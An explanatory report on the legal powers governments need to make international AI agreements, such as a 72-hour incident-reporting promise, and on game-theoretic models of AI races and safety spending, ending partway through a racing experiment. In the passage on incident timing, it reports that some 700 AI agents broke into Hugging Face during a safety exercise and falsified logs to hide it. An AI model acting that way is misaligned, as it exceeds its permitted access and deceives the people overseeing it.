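# Government powers to join international AI agreements and reduce racing between states

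## What does it take for a country to join an agreement on AI?

An international agreement on AI is an understanding between governments about how they will develop, test, use or limit artificial intelligence. Interest in such agreements has grown because a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable systems, and their governments now compete too. Researchers worry about *race dynamics*, in which each side's fear of falling behind pushes it to develop AI faster and less carefully than it otherwise would. An agreement could ease that pressure if each side could count on the others to take the same precautions. Whether a government can make and keep such a promise depends on the powers its law gives to particular people and offices.

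One race is between *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models of their time. They compete for customers, investment and staff, and a developer that spends three more months on safety tests may see a rival release first. Researchers use formal models to work out when a developer would cut its tests short to avoid this. The other race is between states, for economic and military advantage. A Carnegie Endowment working paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treats the two races together as an obstacle to global rules, because major powers and leading companies both want the rewards of the technology and so have a reason to resist such rules.

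The race between companies and the race between states also speed each other up. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States, China and other powers aim to lead in AI because they see it as important to competitiveness and national security. A government that thinks this way treats its companies' lead as a national asset and becomes reluctant to impose safety rules that might slow them down. The companies can argue that any delay helps the foreign rival. Officials abroad see each new model as a gain for the other state and press their own developers to catch up. In September 2026, President Trump spoke of AI advances as the country's own, though most of them belong to private companies. Just after Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, he said the United States would not share its advances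 with China because it was so far ahead, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng về ‘sự cố AI’*.

### Three kinds of instrument

A *binding agreement* creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document called a memorandum can therefore bind, if the states meant it to. (The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. It accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a signature.)

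The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Each party must adopt laws or other measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is a weak remedy for racing because Article 3 excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. Much of a frontier developer's riskiest work is research of this kind.

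A *non-binding arrangement* is a political or technical understanding that creates no legal obligation. The United States and the United Kingdom signed one on 18 September 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. It uses "Participants" and "intend" where a treaty would use "Parties" and "shall", and a closing clause rules out any legally binding obligation or commitment to spend money. A government that ignores such an arrangement loses goodwill, but nobody has a legal claim against it.

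Governments accept that weakness because these texts are quick to agree. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts that negotiating and ratifying conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress will start with non-binding agreements and declarations. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that US policy has also been moving away from treaties.

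In a *technical partnership*, public bodies that test or study AI agree to share methods, findings or staff. These partnerships are also usually non-binding, but they are distinct in that specialists do the work. Australia and the United Kingdom signed one for their AI institutes in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its own. Its aims, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), are to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, do joint research on measuring and managing them, and support an international network of similar bodies.

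### The people who understand the models and the people who can sign

A *national AI institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI and works with counterparts abroad. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gained early access to models through memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to NIST (2026), developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the systems can do, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

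This makes institute staff the natural people to judge whether an AI incident is serious, but it does not let them commit their country to anything. Other states need to know who can make commitments for a country, so under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, only heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can, by virtue of their office, perform every act needed to make a treaty. Anyone else normally needs *full powers*, a document from the competent authority naming that person as the state's representative.

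Technical knowledge ends up elsewhere because testing models takes engineers and a working relationship with companies, and governments tend to house both in departments for commerce, industry or technology. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed their countries' April 2024 agreement to test advanced models together, as Claims Journal's *US, Britain Announce Formal Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024) reported. Neither office is on the Article 7 list, which hardly matters for a memorandum about joint testing but would matter for a treaty. The split also creates practical problems, since diplomats working without engineers may agree on a threshold that can't be measured, and engineers may find a good threshold but lack the power to commit their government to it.

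### One promise from start to finish

Suppose two states, each home to frontier developers, agree to report serious AI incidents to each other within 72 hours. Neither has to slow down or hand over a model, but they still have to go through eight steps: obtaining a mandate, negotiating, signing, giving final consent, passing domestic law, exchanging information, checking compliance, and amending or leaving the agreement.

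**Mandate.** Someone at the top of the government has to decide whether negotiators may seek this promise and how far they may go, including whether it covers military systems and whether they may offer details of a company's unreleased model. This authority is political and comes from whoever directs foreign policy. If someone without it concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention unless the state later confirms it. An institute director's promise to warn a foreign colleague within three days may start a useful habit, but it doesn't commit the state.

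**Negotiating.** A negotiating team needs both diplomatic authority and technical knowledge, and the talks can be slow. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) recounts that the Council of Europe's convention took roughly two years, with governments from inside and outside Europe, companies and civil society taking part. The 72-hour text would be far shorter, but two parts of it are hard to negotiate.

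Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* already differ on how "serious" an incident should be to set off a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the US and China to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover many more events.

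The other is when the time limit for giving a warning starts. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the time limit runs from the event itself, an incident like that could put a state in breach before anyone there knew about it. If it runs from when the government finds out, a government could avoid ever having to give a warning by not asking its companies. Starting it when the developer discovers the incident is a fair compromise, though it works only if the developer has to tell the government.

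**Signing.** A signature binds the state at once if the treaty provides for this or the negotiators otherwise agreed to it. If not, the signature marks the text as final, and the state decides later whether to consent to be bound. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not yet consented must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state that signed the 72-hour promise would probably break this duty if it then banned its companies from reporting incidents, but probably not if it merely stayed silent about an incident the following week. For either kind of signature, the person signing needs full powers or must hold one of the offices that make them unnecessary.

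A state gives **final consent** when it formally tells the others that it accepts the obligation, most often by ratification. Many countries require their legislature's approval first. The European Parliament backed the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

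Five months later, in late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed only one ratification, the EU's, and 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, before it takes effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, offers two explanations for the delay. Ratifying is harder than signing because it can take a parliamentary vote, coordination between ministries and new legislation. Also, once the convention is in force, its members will begin meeting to interpret it and monitor how each of them applies it, which some governments may not be eager to start. The article uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive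 hard law" for a treaty that is legally binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

Two states need only each other's consent, so the 72-hour promise would not need a minimum number of ratifications to take effect. They could also agree to apply it provisionally while their legislatures considered it.

**Domestic law.** A treaty makes the state responsible for reporting incidents, but the first people to know about an incident usually work for a company. Triolo told VOA that both the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Setting up such a system takes *implementing law*, which in most countries means legislation or a regulation under an existing statute. The company's deadline has to be much shorter than the state's. If the state must report within 72 hours of an incident's discovery and the developer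 within 24, officials have two days to check the facts, decide whether the event crosses the threshold and clear a message. If the developer also has 72 hours, officials may have no time to do this.

A state that consents to a treaty before passing the laws needed to carry it out takes a risk, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using its own law as an excuse for failing to perform. It also cannot easily argue that its consent was invalid because officials skipped a domestic procedure, since the violation must have been manifest and must have concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The EU took the safer course of legislating before it ratified the AI convention. On ratifying, it declared that it would use its existing AI Act to apply the convention to private companies.

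**Exchanging information.** A government needs separate powers to receive a company's report and to pass it to a foreign government. The report may contain trade secrets, personal data or classified material, and an official needs legal permission to send each of these abroad. Governments also need someone on duty to handle the exchange. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident touching nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The duty officer therefore needs authority to bypass several layers of superiors. Competition makes exchange between rivals harder, because an honest account of what went wrong may reveal what a model can do. Triolo expected the durability of a US-China channel to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

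**Checking compliance.** *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on parties to report on themselves, first within two years of joining, and on domestic oversight bodies, to which each party must give the necessary powers, expertise and resources. It does not provide for foreign inspectors. Under the 72-hour promise, silence could mean that nothing happened or that someone hid an incident. If an agent attacks a hospital across the border, the victim state has its own evidence, but other states have none if an incident stays inside a developer's data centre. To check for hidden incidents of this kind, a government needs the power to demand a company's records. If the agreement also allows foreign inspections, the government needs a legal basis for admitting the inspectors to private premises.

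A treaty definition of "serious" written for this year's AI models may be out of date next year. Amending a treaty requires the parties' agreement and often the same domestic approvals as the original. The AI convention is stricter than the default rules because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Negotiators of the 72-hour promise could put the threshold for "serious" in a technical annex and let the two institutes update it, if the treaty and both countries' laws gave the institutes that power.

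How a state can leave an agreement depends first on its exit clause. A party can quit the AI convention with a little over three months' notice. The US-UK memorandum sets a longer period, 180 days, if the two sides cannot agree on a date, but it creates no legal duty to wait. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach is a separate ground for leaving. If one state deliberately hid a major incident, the other could invoke the breach to suspend its own warnings or end the agreement. The state invoking the breach would have to give notice in writing, and unless a head of state, head of government or foreign minister signed the notice, the official who delivered it might have to produce full powers.

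## Why can a race reduce spending on safety?

How strict an AI agreement has to be depends on why developers cut safety work. If a developer would rather be careful whenever its rival is careful, a believable assurance from the rival may be enough. If it would rather cut safety work even then, the agreement needs inspections and penalties. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps tell these situations apart.

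*Safety investment* is the time, money, staff and computing power that a developer puts into making its systems safe instead of more capable. In a race, this investment makes the developer less likely to finish first, but much of the benefit goes to other people, since a disaster would also hurt those who had no part in building the system.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each must choose whether to do its safety work or skip it. If both choose the same, each wins with probability 1/2. If only one skips the work, its chance of winning rises to q. A winner that skipped the work causes a disaster with probability d, while one that did the work never causes one. A disaster leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rival, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse a developer finds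 a rival's safe win than its own. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When both are careful, each can expect 1 − e/2. A developer that skips the work while its rival is careful can expect q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − e). The second amount is larger, so breaking mutual safety pays, when

d < e(q − 1/2)/q.

Enmity and the extra chance of winning both push the threshold up. Take q = 0.8 and d = 0.3. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

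| Choices | Payoff if e = 1 | Payoff if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| It skips, the rival is careful | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| It is careful, the rival skips | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Both skip | 0.35 | 0.525 |

With e = 1 the threshold is 0.375, which is above d, and the result is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each developer does better by skipping, whether its rival is careful (0.56 against 0.50) or careless (0.35 against 0.20). Both therefore skip and get 0.35 each, although they could have had 0.50 each by both being careful, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30 per cent. Promising to be careful changes nothing by itself, because each developer would break the promise whatever it expected the other to do.

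With e = 0.5 the threshold drops to 0.1875, and a developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but still does better by skipping safety work if its rival is careless. This is an *assurance game*, which some researchers call a trust dilemma. Both developers being careful is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only its own choice, and so is both being careless. At these payoffs a developer should do its safety work if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. Assurance that the rival will be careful can therefore be enough to make a developer careful, and an agreement that gives this assurance would be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party would prefer to keep it, given what the others would do if it cheated.

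A higher risk can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With e = 1, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 0.375 and in an assurance game when d is between 0.375 and 0.6. Above 0.6, each would be careful whatever the other did. Nobody knows the real values of d, e or q, so people who agree on this reasoning can still disagree about which game real developers are in.

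Researchers disagree about whether the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as one, on the grounds that a state fears being overtaken now more than it fears losing control of its AI later. Katzke and Futerman, and Young, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), argue that it is a trust dilemma, because racing makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

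Public statements by company leaders don't show whether the race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Players in either game would answer like this because they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat once the pause began.

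### How much safety a team gives up

Real developers can choose how much safety work to do, and they differ in skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a model with both features. Researchers still build on it or dispute it in later models of AI races.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the two-player game, a team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

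The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes who wins if µ is 10, but it can outweigh any difference in skill if µ is 0.5. Raising µ or lowering enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Suppose all teams have safety level s and one team lowers its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams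 choose complete safety.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Weaker teams cut safety more because they are less likely to win otherwise. Each team's safety level is x/(1 + e(n − 1)).

In the third case, everyone knows everything, and the leader's safety level s depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up could match the leader's score by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal at s = Δ/e. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would be tempted to overtake it, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

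Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Their own | x/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 33% | 78% | 67% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, a race is always safest when teams don't know their own capability or how close their rivals are, because each team then has to choose its precautions for the average case. A team that learns it is weak takes fewer precautions, and it sometimes wins because the others are weaker still. Once everyone's capability is public, a strong team also takes fewer precautions if another strong team is just behind it. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information.

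The second column of percentages shows that when skill and enmity both matter little, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. More information therefore doesn't always make the race more dangerous. With two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level when capabilities are public, but raises it by only a third when they are private.

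Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. The risk falls because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues had found that publishing capabilities was more dangerous than keeping them private. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft of work published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, Emery, Park and Trager traced this result to the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule even a tiny lead guarantees victory, so a small cut in safety can be worth a great deal. They made winning partly a matter of luck and varied how decisive a lead was. Publication was still more dangerous in highly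 decisive races, but it was often safer in less decisive ones. Rivals who learned they were far apart relaxed, while those who learned they were close still raced, and as luck came to matter more the first effect outweighed the second.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's system can cause harm. When the losers' systems are dangerous too, total risk goes up. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the precautions of others. Real AI development is closer to this version, since a developer in second place still releases its models.

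### Two firms that can see each other's speed

In both of those models, each team chooses only once. A real developer can speed up when a rival does, and the prospect of that response may discourage the rival from speeding up first. Fudenberg and Koh studied this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). That month, Amodei called for *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up.

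The model has two firms, each of which can set its speed at any moment between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level. If it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows the further above it goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both gain when they advance together. Each firm sees changes in the other's capability immediately.

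The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safe level worth exactly as much as it is worth under the real, rising rate. They found two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study (in which firms react only to the current state of the race) keeps them pacing for ever from a level start.
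- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a race at all costs is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of keeping to the safe speed. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer the race, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The race may still be bad for everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm benefits from slowing down briefly even if its rival never will.

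In the middle range, between the two cutoffs, the firms play an assurance game, so whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A firm that is slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace as well, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival will keep racing, the leader races too, because it gets 0.3448 by racing from the start, only slightly more than the 0.3396 it gets by slowing down for a while.

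The 0.56 reward for being the only one to cheat in the two-player game disappears when a rival can see a firm speed up, because the rival soon speeds up too. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer it to a race, under fairly general profits and provided the hazard never gets too high. Both firms pace unless one departs from the plan, after which both race forever.

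Firms can again gain from cheating when they can hide their progress. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay before a rival sees an advance. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate hazards, firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. A firm may therefore benefit from letting outsiders report on its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator in the company, such as the non-profit METR.

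Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing in the model. But a racing equilibrium can remain even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

A developer may hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because others would bear part of the harm, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Each motive calls for a different remedy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the motives in a model with three labs.

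The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

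Gan asks how much a further month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risk rates over the whole period, before a lab would accept it. An industry acting as one would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting its profits later. A racing lab would require about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Later profits again account for 0.25 points, and the shared hazard adds 0.50 because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

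| Rule of the game | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but this share depends on which motive Gan removes first. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed,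 including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

The starting numbers matter as much. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50 per cent on research, so the 7.5 is whatever discounting and shared hazard couldn't explain. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest would make them choose 50 per cent. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

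The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If only one lab adopts the common rule's speed of 0.06 per cent, the others slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab. If every lab must instead use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, five times the original share, the risk falls only to 54 per cent, because the labs respond by racing harder. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to about 4 per cent. Rules on safety spending can therefore lose part of their effect if they do not also limit speed.

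### When a bigger disaster doesn't slow anyone down

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that greater danger helps restrain a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do.

Tan considers two states close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, nearly all of which goes to the leader. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that does harm D to each state. The leader therefore expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower gets nothing if the system is safe and suffers the same harm if it isn't, so it expects −(1 − π)D. Because the catastrophe term is the same for both, a state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however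 large D is.

If I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, leading beats following when V is above 20, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". At V = 60, for example, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each side tries to lead even though it expects a loss either way. If D doubles to 200, the region extends from 20 to 220.

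Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival immediately deploys an equally unsafe system. Waiting therefore can't lead to the outcome in which neither deploys, which would be worth 0 in the example, better than both −30 and −50. It also gives no one more time for safety research. In the two-player game, by contrast, a careful developer facing a careless one still reduces the chance of disaster from 30 to 24 per cent. Tan accepts that timing matters, and discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race has begun. In that model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, so a large enough danger can prevent a race from starting, though in Tan's model it can't stop one that is nearly over.

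Tan adds that a state may hurry because it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and the rival's with probability 0.5, then with the same costs as before, the value at which it would deploy drops from 20 to zero. Both states can believe at once that their own system is safer, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the more this belief speeds them up.

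Tan examines two remedies. The first is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A deposit large enough to remove the problem fully would be twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help. The second is for the winner to share the prize with the follower, who would need about 45 per cent of its value, V, in the numerical example. That is a lot to ask of a winner, but negotiators could write it into a treaty.

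### What happens when an industry splits up

Governments often want more competitors in a market, but in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms increases the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed.

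They also find that each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's argument, but here it applies only in a crowded industry.

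Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to spend some of them on safety so that it survives to benefit. When there are many, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that limits computing power to slow the race could therefore do harm if there are only a few firms.

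Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of labs, but in a different experiment, where each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of the existing stock. The risk is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan assumes here that if all labs choose the same research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab adds to the danger instead, each lab may do less capability research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

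The two models differ more over whether restraint by one developer leads others to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to do the same, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In the main calibration, the other labs do not respond to a small step back by one lab. A government that hopes to set an example by restraining its own companies is relying on the result described by UChicago Harris.

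### Close races and open books

Armstrong and colleagues and Emery and colleagues both find that close races are more dangerous, at least when the rivals know how close they are. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that cooperation can be easiest when rivals are tied. In their model, two tied firms slightly above the safe limit can pause together until safety research catches up. A firm that is ahead must first let its rival draw level, and if safety is far enough behind, it prefers to keep its lead and continue racing, even at the risk of disaster.

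These results come from different assumptions about time and reward. The earlier models, which fit a race to a single decisive breakthrough, have one prize and one decision, so a runner-up just behind the leader has a strong incentive to make a last cut in safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* fits years of competition between products, because firms earn profits throughout and rivals respond immediately when one pulls ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people behave in a race by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development.

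The models differ on transparency partly because they make different things visible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn every team's strength before making their only choice, so two rivals can find out that they are closely matched. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side sees the other change pace early enough to respond. Gan considers labs that publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule, although Gan notes that real releases come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

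Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again, and that each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

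Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time for safety work. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring would show a lagging state that its rival was about to deploy, and the lagging state might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Negotiators can't easily get the early calming effect without risking this later rush, because a report that proves a developer is keeping to an agreed pace may also show how close it is to winning.

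## Does racing reduce safety work in practice?

Models of AI races show how competition could make a developer cut its safety work. Showing that this happens in practice is harder, because nobody can observe what the same developer would have done without rivals. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from a laboratory game, a survey of experts and documents in which developers explain their decisions.

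### A race for two pounds

The closest thing to a direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Races lasted 9.6 rounds on average.

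Unsafe development also earned players more points straight away. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who had taken more steps by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

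These rules reward being slightly less careful than a rival. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, against someone who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe will tie and earn 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins 110.4 points but has a 10 per cent risk of losing them, for an average of about 99.

Before collecting data, the two researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. Participants in a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, did so 64 per cent of the time.

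They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players followed their rivals. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of switching to an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of switching to about 65 per cent.

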